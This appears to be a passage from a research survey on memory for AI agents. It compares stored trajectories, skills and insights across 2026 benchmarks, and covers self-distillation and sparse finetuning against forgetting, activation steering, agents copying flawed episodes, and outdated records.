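The prime-agent harness did worse than just storing the demonstrations and showing them again. Qwen had no measurable savings, while GLM saved 25% over three runs but only 12% in the main comparison, which could be due to chance.

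GLM had written down a rule for every task, but prime-agent showed it only six stored entries per puzzle and selected them before the puzzle was known. The right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns (26%), about the same rate as picking six of 25 rules at random. This was a failure of retrieval, and the model might well have used the right rule if it had received it. One alternative is to load a short index at the start of each session, as Claude Code does with the first 200 lines of its memory file, so that the model at least has a list of what it can look up.

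Lenton and colleagues found other faults when they ran three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. In prime-agent, an entry lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. The hermes-agent harness loaded its skills every time, but they contained only general advice, and openclaw never moved anything into lasting memory. Telling the agents to save to memory generously produced a clear improvement only in prime-agent, where savings on familiar rules reached 42%.

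Expert guidance helped much more. It told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and run it whenever the rule came up again. With this guidance, GPT-6 Luna saved 62–72% in all three harnesses. As *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, an agent can also run a stored program against its recorded history to find where the two differ.

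None of the harness methods measurably helped with new rules, although all the rules draw on the same 160 basic operations. But when Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate GLM's replies in situations Qwen itself had reached, its spending on new rules fell by 29%. Part of this improvement came from learning to operate the prime-agent harness, since untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with it and 31 without it. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles. This method requires a stronger model to learn from, which the best agents don't have.

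The results may understate what the harnesses can do. Some of prime-agent's skills, including the one for refining its memory, failed to load during the experiments. Most runs also used fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three levels.

### Better models, better memory or more context?

None of these experiments varied the model, the memory design and the amount of context together, so they don't establish exactly how much each contributed to the gains. They show the effect of changing one while the others stay roughly the same.

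On short sequences, more context was a good substitute for memory design. With Sonnet 4.6, full history captured 25% of the headroom, compared with 18% for the notepad. In *Continual-ARC*, replaying raw demonstrations beat the agents' own notes. Neither full history nor raw replay relies on the model to pick out what matters, which probably explains both results. But having the relevant material in the input seems to matter more than having all of it. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full history while showing the model only a selection of what had happened, and in LifelongAgentBench, adding more past trajectories eventually stopped helping.

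Stronger models didn't always learn more. On Continual Learning Bench, Gemini 3 Flash captured 16% of its headroom when given its full history, compared with 6% for the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same condition. Sonnet 4.6 also gained more than Opus 4.7. The evidence that better models learn more comes mainly from Anthropic's tests, in which later generations checked their rules and read their notes without a reminder. Anthropic sells these models, and the available accounts describe the notes in more detail than the scores, but the change in behaviour is large.

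The largest difference in any single comparison came from memory design. Guidance about what to store and how to check it raised GLM's saving on familiar rules from 25% to 74%, with no change to the model. The same guidance did almost nothing for Qwen, and GLM's notes alone didn't help it either. Qwen saved 34% only when it received both the guidance and notes that GLM had written under that guidance. A model therefore has to be good enough to use a well-designed memory, but many of the models in these tests could already have gained much more with better harnesses.

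## Do stored procedures help later tasks more than stored episodes?

Neither form is better in general. In controlled comparisons from 2026, detailed records of past attempts tended to help most when the next task closely resembled an old one, while short general advice tended to help most when the tasks had less in common. Skill files helped agents with tasks they had already attempted, but often did not help with new tasks of the same kind.

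### The same attempts as a trace or a skill

A fair comparison of stored procedures and episodes has to build both from the same attempts. Jiang and colleagues did this in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. For each task, they selected five earlier attempts, with the mix ranging from all successful to all failed. They gave the agent either a cleaned-up trace of these attempts or a skill file written from them. They call the trace "workflow memory", but it keeps the commands and many of the mistakes of particular attempts, so it is closer to an episode than to a procedure.

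In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of cases with the skill, 55.9% with the trace and 59.1% with neither. The skill led the trace by about 6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). Agents with the trace ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for agents with the skill, probably because the trace contained long explorations and dead ends. Agents with the skill misapplied or ignored its advice in 10.0% of cases. Skills nearly eliminated failures in setting up the software (0.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% without memory), but wrong algorithms remained almost as common as without memory.

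The result depends heavily on which attempts the memory came from. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Five successes: trace | Five successes: skill | Five failures: trace | Five failures: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 44.5 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
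| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 53.1 | 66.9 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

When all five attempts had succeeded, the skill beat the trace in every row. When all five had failed, the trace did better in five of the six rows, and the skill was always worse than no memory. A skill presents its steps as the right way to do a task, so it does more harm than a trace if those steps never worked. The model that writes the skill also needs information about which attempts succeeded. With three successes and two failures, Gemini solved 74.6% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks using a skill written with this information and 40.0% using one written without it.

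Being short doesn't fully explain the skill's advantage. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, the success rate was 79.2% with the skill, compared with 47.7% with a brief plan drawn from the task's instructions and 59.2% with a general template for testing first. But the attempts seem to have come from the test tasks themselves, so the experiment measures how well an agent reuses experience of a task it has already tried. Testing whether a skill works on new tasks would require a different experiment.

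### New tasks of the same kind

Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillEvolBench*. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families, such as fixing bugs that span several files or converting documents between formats. The agent first attempts three tasks from each family, and a separate model call updates its skills from the results. The harness then freezes the skills and gives the agent three harder tasks from the same family. In a family about refunds, the first might bury the refund request in a longer complaint, the second might offer a shortcut that passes a superficial check, and the third might combine the refund with an exchange.

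The table shows the average success on the harder tasks for ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| What the agent could use | Success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 34.7 |
| Condensed trajectories from the same family | 37.6 |
| Its own skills, revised only after failures | 32.1 |
| Its own skills, revised after every attempt | 35.1 |
| A skill edited by people, never revised | 32.2 |
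| A skill edited by people, revised after every attempt | 35.5 |

Condensed trajectories did best, and two of the four kinds of skill did worse than no memory. When agents repeated the learning tasks with their own skills, revised only after failures, they solved 44.1% of them, compared with 40.1% for agents without memory. But the same skills lowered success on the new tasks. Lei and colleagues conclude that writing the skill discards details that later tasks need.

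A shortage of examples may also be a cause. With only three attempts, a model has little basis for distinguishing what holds across a family of tasks from what was true of only one. Revising skills only after failures makes the shortage worse because it ignores the evidence in successful attempts.

Longer skills didn't help. When the harness required each revision to add or update a script, template or reference file, agents succeeded 1.1 percentage points less often on average with their own skills than with no memory. Gemini 3 Flash built one of the largest libraries, and its success rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

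All these differences are small. Condensed trajectories produced about 23 more successes in 900 attempts than the agents' best self-written skills, while success rates differed by 42 percentage points between the easiest and hardest of the benchmark's six types of work.

These results seem to contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, in which skills beat traces. But their traces were long enough to use up the agents' time, whereas Lei and colleagues' harness reduced each attempt to a structured summary with the test results attached. A short record of an episode is much less of a burden than a full trace and still includes what happened. Comparing a long episode with a short procedure therefore varies both how much text the agent has to read and how general that text is.

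### Tasks of a different kind

Storing detail is riskier when the earlier tasks followed a different procedure. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) compared trajectories with "insights", short pieces of strategy that a model draws from them. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents learned to put a clean object somewhere. Some had first done 200 tasks that involved putting an object somewhere without cleaning it. In BabyAI, where an agent moves around a simple grid of rooms, agents learned to find an object after earlier tasks that included opening doors and picking things up. The table shows the percentage of separate test tasks that agents solved.

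| Experience before the test | ALFWorld: trajectories | ALFWorld: insights | BabyAI: trajectories | BabyAI: insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 | 49 | 49 |
| 200 tasks of the target kind | 80.5 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| 200 tasks of another kind, then 200 of the target kind | 71.0 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |

When all the experience came from the target kind of task, trajectories beat insights by 15 points in ALFWorld and 7.5 in BabyAI. Adding earlier experience from another kind of task lowered scores with trajectories but raised scores with insights. A trajectory from the simpler household task runs "take, go, place", so an agent that copies it leaves out the cleaning that the target task requires. In ALFWorld, nearly all of the drop came from test tasks that the agent could not solve without memory, where the added experience cut success with trajectories by 26 points. Success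 rose slightly on tasks that the agent could already solve without memory.

Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract memories transfer more reliably. Their figures support this, but forward transfer alone overstates how well insights performed. In ALFWorld, experience with the other kind of task raised the score with insights by 6.5 points and lowered the score with trajectories by 9.5. The final scores were still only one point apart because the score with insights had started much lower. In BabyAI, indexing each insight separately instead of in bundles raised forward transfer from 9 to 15 points, but the final score was 47%, compared with 55% for bundles.

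The retrieval method also made a large difference in ALFWorld. Agents that looked up separately indexed insights repeatedly during a task, not just at the start, scored 79.5% after experience of the target kind alone and 78.0% after both kinds. The first score is slightly lower than with trajectories, and the second is 7 points higher. The same method gave no such benefit in BabyAI.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, found a similar pattern with coding agents. They used six benchmarks, from programming contests to machine-learning research, and gave the agent three memories per task, drawn only from the other benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts rose with the generality of the memory:

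| Memory from other benchmarks | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3 |
| Trajectories (commands and their results) | 53.4 |
| Workflows (selected commands with a goal) | 53.8 |
| Summaries of what happened and why | 54.6 |
| Insights that avoid task details | 56.0 |

The order is consistent with detail hurting performance, but the gaps are small. The best result was about 18 more tasks completed than with no memory, out of roughly 490. Kim and colleagues tested generality directly by comparing insights that revealed a lot about their original task with insights that revealed little, and also found a small difference. The more general insights scored 1.1 points higher.

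Agents mostly carried over ways of working. Algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the successes that memory made possible. In one case, an agent used an insight from a programming contest, to write a few quick tests inside the command line, when checking a repair to Django, a large web framework. Trajectories from other benchmarks contain such habits too, but an agent has to pick them out from commands that don't fit the new task. With trajectories, success on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 31.5% to 27.0%.

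### Helpful and harmful histories

An agent accumulates many kinds of experience as it works, and some of it will be misleading. PATH-Bench (August 2026) controls this mix. It uses 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, which the agent answers in a single reply, and 120 tool-use tasks from WildToolBench, each a conversation with four user requests. Yang and colleagues excluded tasks that strong models already solved reliably.

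To estimate whether task i helps with task j, they gave a model task i as a worked example and measured the change in its score on task j:

Mᵢ,ⱼ = S(j | example i) − S(j | no example).

They repeated this for all 14,280 ordered pairs in each set, with three models and five runs per model, or more than 200,000 attempts per set. A pair counts as helpful if the average gain is positive for at least two of the three models, and as harmful if it is negative for at least two. They built the histories without the pairs on which no two models agreed, about 15% of the total. Order matters within a pair, so a hard task may help with an easy one even if the easy one doesn't help with the hard one.

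The labels remained accurate when Yang and colleagues combined several examples. On programming tasks, 3 to 12 helpful examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by 9 to 14 points, and the same numbers of harmful ones lowered them by 10 to 16. But the labels describe the effect of reading a whole example. A task that misleads a model as a whole example might still yield a useful general lesson, so the method may suit some kinds of memory better than others.

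In each test sequence, the agent attempts the same probe task before and after a warm-up of five helpful tasks, and then at intervals during 100 further tasks. In a helpful history, 70% of those 100 tasks are helpful to the probe, and in a harmful history 70% are harmful. Yang and colleagues used 50 sequences for each kind of history in each task set and ran each sequence five times. All eight agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they differed only in their memory.

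The table shows average performance over all tasks, as a percentage.

| Agent | What it keeps | Coding: helpful history | Coding: harmful history | Tool use: helpful history | Tool use: harmful history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 70.2 | 67.7 | 42.8 | 43.0 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | Past trajectories | 70.0 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Past trajectories | 70.5 | 67.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
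| MemRL | Past attempts with learned utilities | 71.0 | 68.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| SimpleMem | Condensed guidance | 69.0 | 66.4 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows | 65.6 | 62.0 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| CLIN | Rules about cause and effect | 68.9 | 67.1 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | 73.9 | 71.0 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | 70.8 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 40.9 |

AutoSkill did best on coding and CLIN on tool use. Yang and colleagues conclude that task-specific experience suits single-turn coding, while abstractions suit multi-step conversations. Some of the results fit this conclusion. CLIN and SimpleMem scored below the baseline on coding and more than 3 points above it on tool use.

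The conclusion depends on counting AutoSkill as an agent that keeps task-specific experience, although it stores skills and the same paper groups it with the skill agents. If skills count as procedures, the best memory for coding was procedural. The agents that keep trajectories or past attempts averaged 70.5% on coding with helpful histories, barely above the baseline. On tool use, the simplest of them, BGE-M3 RAG, came within a point of CLIN. No agent came first on any measure in both task sets, so the table is stronger evidence that a memory that works for one kind of task may not work for another than it is that episodes suit coding.

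The order of tasks can also change which memory looks best. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two different orders. CLIN ranked first for average performance in one order, with Agent Workflow Memory second, but in the other order Agent Workflow Memory ranked first and CLIN last.

### Learning quickly and keeping it

Memories that helped at first didn't always keep helping. On coding tasks with harmful histories, HippoRAG-v2 had the highest forward transfer (7.0 points) but also 16.2 points of forgetting. AutoSkill had nearly the same forward transfer (6.7 points) with only 7.9 points of forgetting.

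Both results are possible because PATH-Bench measures forward transfer from the first probe and forgetting from the second, which is taken after the warm-up. HippoRAG-v2's later probe scores averaged about 7 points above the first probe and 10 below the second (6.0 points of backward transfer minus 16.2 of forgetting), so the five warm-up tasks must have raised its score by about 17 points. AutoSkill gained only about 7 points from the warm-up but kept almost all of them. HippoRAG-v2's pattern would be more useful for an agent that will do a few similar tasks in a row, and AutoSkill's for one that will meet the same task again months later.

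The same arithmetic shows a problem with comparing harmful and helpful histories. BGE-M3 RAG gained about 20 points from the warm-up in the harmful sequences and 6 in the helpful ones, although both warm-ups consist of five helpful tasks. The probes in the harmful sequences evidently left more room to improve during the warm-up, so the agent also had more to lose afterwards. This probably exaggerates the extra forgetting in harmful histories, and it explains why several agents had higher forward transfer in them.

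A shorter experiment compared the effects of helpful and harmful experience on the same probe. The agent attempted the probe before, between and after two groups of five coding tasks, with each group either entirely helpful or entirely harmful. All eight agents improved on the next probe after five helpful tasks. After five harmful tasks, CLIN, MemRL, AutoSkill and SkillClaw still improved, but Agent Workflow Memory, SimpleMem and both agents that retrieve trajectories got worse. BGE-M3 RAG, one of the two that retrieve trajectories, fell the most, by 14.7 points.

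Seven of the eight agents recovered when helpful tasks followed harmful ones, and five lost part of their gain when the order was reversed. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards recent experience, but an agent that weighted all its experience equally would also improve after helpful tasks and decline after harmful ones. A stronger test would compare the final scores of these two orders, since the memory then holds the same mixture and only the order differs.

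### Deciding when the task arrives

Yang and colleagues' filter, Selective Experience Use, lets an agent wait until a new task arrives to decide what form a stored experience should take. After the agent's memory retrieves material as usual, one extra model call compares all of it with the task and either keeps the text unchanged, replaces it with a summary of whatever applies, or discards it. The harness never saves the summary, so the same trajectory can serve as a detailed example for one task and as general advice for another.

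Yang and colleagues tested the filter with HippoRAG-v2, Agent Workflow Memory and AutoSkill on 20 sequences for each kind of history. The filter reduced forgetting by up to 16.8 points, with reductions in all 12 combinations of agent, task set and history, and raised forward transfer in 10 of them. Agent Workflow Memory's average performance on coding rose by 2.9 points with helpful histories and 4.8 with harmful ones.

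However, less forgetting didn't always mean better performance. On coding, the filter lowered the average score of AutoSkill, the best agent, by 2.2 points with helpful histories and 3.3 with harmful ones. A filter that discarded everything would also end forgetting, apart from random fluctuations, because the agent would have no gains from memory to lose. The filter is most useful where retrieval returns a lot of unsuitable material. AutoSkill already selects its skills before using them, so filtering them again may have removed mostly good ones.

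Kim and colleagues got a less favourable result from a related method. On three coding benchmarks, agents solved 63.0% of tasks with retrieved insights as written, 60.8% when a model first rewrote the insights to suit the task, and 58.4% without memory. The insights were already short and general, so there was little to remove. It is also hard for a model to predict at the start of a long task which advice the agent will need later.

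### Searching logs or reading notes

Writing notes in advance may seem unnecessary if a model can condense an experience when a task arrives. Kumar and others argue that an agent should keep complete logs and search them as needed. The GrepMem experiments support this approach for exact facts, which summaries often omitted.

The evidence is weaker for finding out how to do a task. Chen and colleagues tested this with their 99 software bugs and 300 past trajectories. The table compares results when the agent searched for help itself with results when a harness selected a short document and gave it to the agent at the start. Token counts weight each type of token by its relative price.

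| Help available | Bugs fixed (of 99) | Found the related attempt | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | – | 452,000 |
| Agent searches full trajectories | 22 | 22% | 637,000 |
| Agent searches summaries | 24 | 35% | 484,000 |
| Harness selects a structured document | 26.7 | 67% | 374,000 |

The first and last rows are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. The differences in bugs fixed are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in finding the related attempt are large. In a full trajectory, the few words that identify a bug's cause are hard to find among tens of thousands of others.

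The structured document, though, is a condensed episode rather than a general procedure. It describes one past repair in about 270 tokens under four headings: finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. It still names the files and functions involved. Agents mentioned 69% of these names in their later work. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct past attempt directly, agents mentioned 46% of the names in an ordinary summary and 27% of those in the full trajectory. Mentioning a name doesn't prove that it was useful, but the differences suggest that layout affects how much of a record an agent takes in.

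The full system, REM, adds the edits from the old repair only after the agent's work fails a test or check, and removes them after one turn. It fixed 27.6% of the bugs over three runs, compared with 26.9% for the document alone and 25.3% when the harness added the edits as soon as the agent began changing code. Most of the benefit seems to come from the short document, and the timing seems mainly to prevent the old edits from lowering the fix rate.

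So far, the research supports using logs as a source of facts and as a backup, but not as a full replacement for notes. Notes make old experience easier to find, but their writer may overlook details that the log keeps.

### Which tasks favour which form

The most important feature is probably how many steps the new task shares with the old one. For another order paid for by card and voucher, the record of Ana's refund contains every request the agent needs to make, including the format the payment system accepts. For a lost parcel, only general advice carries over, such as looking up the facts before acting. Similar wording is a poor guide to shared steps. "Put X in Y" and "put a clean X in Y" look almost the same, but copied trajectories did the most harm there.

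Episodes are also more useful when a task needs exact details. A procedure can include a step to check how a customer paid, but only the stored episode contains the amounts. When attempts are long, a procedure or a short summary of the episode is more useful than the full trace, which takes up the agent's time and attention.

Procedures become more reliable as successful attempts accumulate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, five successes were enough to produce useful skills, while in Lei and colleagues' experiments, three attempts, successful or not, often weren't enough. The experiments also differed in how new the test tasks were, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the difference. A shop that handles refunds every day can write a good refund procedure within a week, but for a complaint it gets twice a year, keeping a short record of the last one is safer than basing a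 rule on it.

Whether experience helps depends on the model as well as the task. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017, changing the models' ranking. Within a single task, experience usually improved the next solution, but it sometimes made the agent stick with a wrong conclusion or a mediocre approach.

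These findings favour keeping both forms where storage allows. In the *Memp* experiments on ALFWorld, combining trajectories and scripts worked better than using either alone. A harness that keeps the trajectory can also write a new procedure from it when the old one fails, but it can't recover the trajectory from the procedure.

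## Does keeping memory outside the model's weights prevent forgetting?

It prevents one kind of forgetting, because an agent that stores its experience in files instead of training on it doesn't overwrite what the model already learned. But the agent can still get worse at earlier tasks. It may copy an old mistake, trust an outdated note, reuse a method that no longer fits, or fail to find a useful note among newer ones. Newer training methods have made forgetting in the weights much less severe.

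### The case for storing experience in the weights

Training an agent's weights comes closer to human skill than any other way of storing its experience. The learned behavior is available in every task, and the agent doesn't have to search for text or risk misreading it. An agent that does retrieve text may not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 test episodes in which the retrieved text contained the correct, up-to-date value, but the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

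Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, argue that retrieval suits facts better than skills. They want agents to become better programmers through practice, and doubt that retrieving old episodes is enough. Written procedures partly answer this objection, but an agent still has to find and follow them.

### Why fine-tuning overwrites earlier abilities

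The usual way to teach a model a new skill is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce expert solutions token by token. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B this way on a set of chemistry questions. The model's chemistry score rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its average on six general tests fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. Its score on the instruction-following test fell from 74.3% to 35.3%.

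Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive a formula for the damage. Suppose the weights are at a point where small changes can't reduce the error on old tasks, and one small training step then follows the new task alone. The error on the old tasks rises by about

(η² / 2) · gᵀHg.

Here η is the size of the step, g is the direction in which the new task changes the weights, and H describes how sharply the old tasks' error rises in each direction. If the new task changes only weights that the old tasks don't depend on, gᵀHg is zero and the old tasks' error doesn't rise. A training method can therefore reduce forgetting by making smaller changes or by choosing which weights to change.

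Some of the forgetting is also less complete than it looks. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of text-classification tasks and then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into an answer. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together for training methods that replay old examples or imitate the earlier model, and about three quarters of it for plain fine-tuning. Much of the old knowledge was still in the network, but the final layer had become biased towards answers from recent tasks. But retraining the layer requires examples from the old tasks, and the experiments used mostly small models.

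### Self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model in two roles. The "student" is given only the task, and the "teacher" is given the task and an expert's solution. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the shop, the student would get only Ana's refund request, while the teacher would also get a worked example of a refund split between a card and a voucher.

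With x for the task, c for the expert's solution and y for the student's answer, training minimises the average of

log [ π(y | x) / π(y | x, c) ]

over answers that the student itself writes. This is zero when the student behaves as if it had seen the solution. In practice, a variant that swaps the two distributions worked best. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because training became unstable when the teacher was an exact copy.

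The method causes less forgetting because the training target stays close to what the model already does. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them when given a solution. Yet the model given a solution, which serves as the teacher, was only about half as far from the original model as a model after supervised fine-tuning (0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions).

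The table shows scores after training on each of three skills, as percentages. "General" is the average on the six general tests.

| Training | Chemistry: skill | Chemistry: general | Tool use: skill | Tool use: general | Medicine: skill | Medicine: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
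| Fine-tuning, then a repair stage | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than fine-tuning did and lowered general ability by at most one point. A model that learned the three skills in turn through self-distillation kept all of them, whereas the fine-tuned model began to lose each skill as soon as it started on the next.

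Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model facts about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. A model given the right article in its input scored 91%, so self-distillation roughly matched retrieval that never failed. When the teacher saw only the article and no worked answer, the score was 75%, which suggests that training an agent's notes into its weights takes more than the notes themselves.

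Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its input. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. An agent's own trajectories are often flawed, but all the demonstrations in this work were meant to be correct, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed ones to later work.

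### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues limited forgetting by choosing which weights to train. They replaced one layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a "memory layer", a table of a million slots. For each token, the model does four lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots that best match its current internal activity, and combines their contents. A piece of knowledge therefore depends on a small part of the table.

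Training every slot that the new text uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. So Lin and colleagues rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new text) × log [ (B + 1) / (b + 1) ].

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that receives 2% of the lookups and appears in 9 reference batches scores 0.02 × log(1001/10), or about 0.092. A slot that receives 5% of the lookups but appears in 900 reference batches scores only about 0.005. Training changes the highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged.

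In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. With the sparse method, which changed at most 500 slots per step, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. Lin and colleagues used a different optimiser for the sparse method. When they used that optimiser for the other two methods as well, the model forgot less with those methods but also learned less.

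These differences are large, but they concern facts, which a file can store using fewer resources. Lin and colleagues argue for using weights to store skills, but they did not test any skills. Their method also needs a model built with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and reports fast learning with little forgetting, again on questions of fact.

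### Steering the model's activity

Neural Procedural Memory, which Zhao and colleagues proposed as an alternative to written procedures, steers a model without changing the weights or the text. As the model processes a token, each layer represents its current state as a long list of numbers. The harness records these numbers for good and bad behaviour and uses the difference between the two to push the model towards good behaviour.

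The harness first builds contrasting pairs from past attempts. If a task has both successes and failures, it pairs one with the other. If every attempt failed, it compares the useful steps within an attempt with the useless ones, such as repeating a command or trying an action that the environment forbids. For a new task, it finds the most similar past tasks and combines their differences into one direction v. While the model writes, the harness adds this to the internal state h at each token:

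h_new = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push.

With Qwen3-8B, the average score over four sets of tasks was 30.6 without memory, 36.3 with steering, 37.9 with written workflows and 41.9 with both. Steering helped most in ALFWorld, where it raised the success rate from 39.6% to 56.7%, though workflows raised it more, to 62.7%. In BabyAI's grid of rooms, steering raised the score from 11.7 to 14.3, while workflows lowered it to 10.4.

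The method avoids misread instructions, but the harness still has to retrieve the right past tasks. That choice matters a lot. An older method that applies the same direction to every task averaged 22.8, below the model with no memory. A person can delete a past task's entry as they would a file, but they can't read it, and it works only with the model that produced it.

### Flawed episodes that the agent copies

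An agent with frozen weights can still pick up mistakes from its own records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, an effect it calls experience following. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the harness then saves the new attempt, the agent has two bad examples to retrieve.

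Three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, each attempted 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each got right.

| What the harness adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
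| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing in all three cases, though only slightly for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues tested whether copied errors were the cause by rerunning the driving agent with the correct path in place of each stored output. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the harness saved every attempt or only those the language model approved.

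Checking each attempt before storing it can help, but the check has to be good. In driving, an agent that stored attempts approved by the language model still performed worse than one using the fixed set. *ReasoningBank* got useful lessons even with an unreliable judge, perhaps because its entries were general advice rather than complete outputs to copy.

A harness can also remove bad records later. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the resulting attempts had mostly gone badly. When attempts were checked accurately, this raised the hospital agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7%. Deleting rarely retrieved records as well left the score about the same, at 42.9%, and cut the memory from about 1,000 records to 248. When the language model judged the attempts, deleting records that led to poor results lowered the network agent's score from 60.7%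 to 53.1%, because the model misjudged some attempts and good examples were deleted.

### Facts that have changed

A correct record can become wrong when the environment changes. Suppose the shop installs a new payment system in June that takes one request for the full refund and automatically splits the amount between card and voucher. The procedure learned from Ana's refund now causes the kind of errors it used to prevent, but a search for "refund card and voucher" still ranks it first.

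In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm outdated records can do. In a stream of 160 tasks, the tool that works for a given kind of task changes partway through without notice. After a full reversal, an agent that kept every old record succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for one with no memory. Their system, TEPA, reached 95.0%. A simple program with fixed rules chose the actions, so these figures show what happens when an agent always trusts its records. A language model might notice the errors and try something else.

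TEPA files each record under a key, such as "refund, card and voucher", with the method that worked and a count of later results for and against it. It estimates the record's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

where s is the number of supporting results and f the number of conflicting ones. The harness retires the record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. That rule alone would be slow, since a method that had worked ten times would need 25 failures. So the harness also retires a record when its recent success rate drops below 34%, provided there are at least three results. It keeps retired records in an archive in case the old conditions return.

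In another stream, users' preferences reversed. After the reversal, keeping every record led to a success rate of 13.8%, compared with 83.7% with no memory. A version of TEPA that tested new records before using them scored 87.2%. Over the whole stream, this version did about as well as no memory, so retiring old preferences prevented the harm but produced no clear gain.

Outdated memory also harms real models. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to cross a map with deadly cells. It succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4% with outdated entries in its memory, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% with no memory. Checking each entry before use made memory safer for all four models tested, but some were still at least as safe with no memory.

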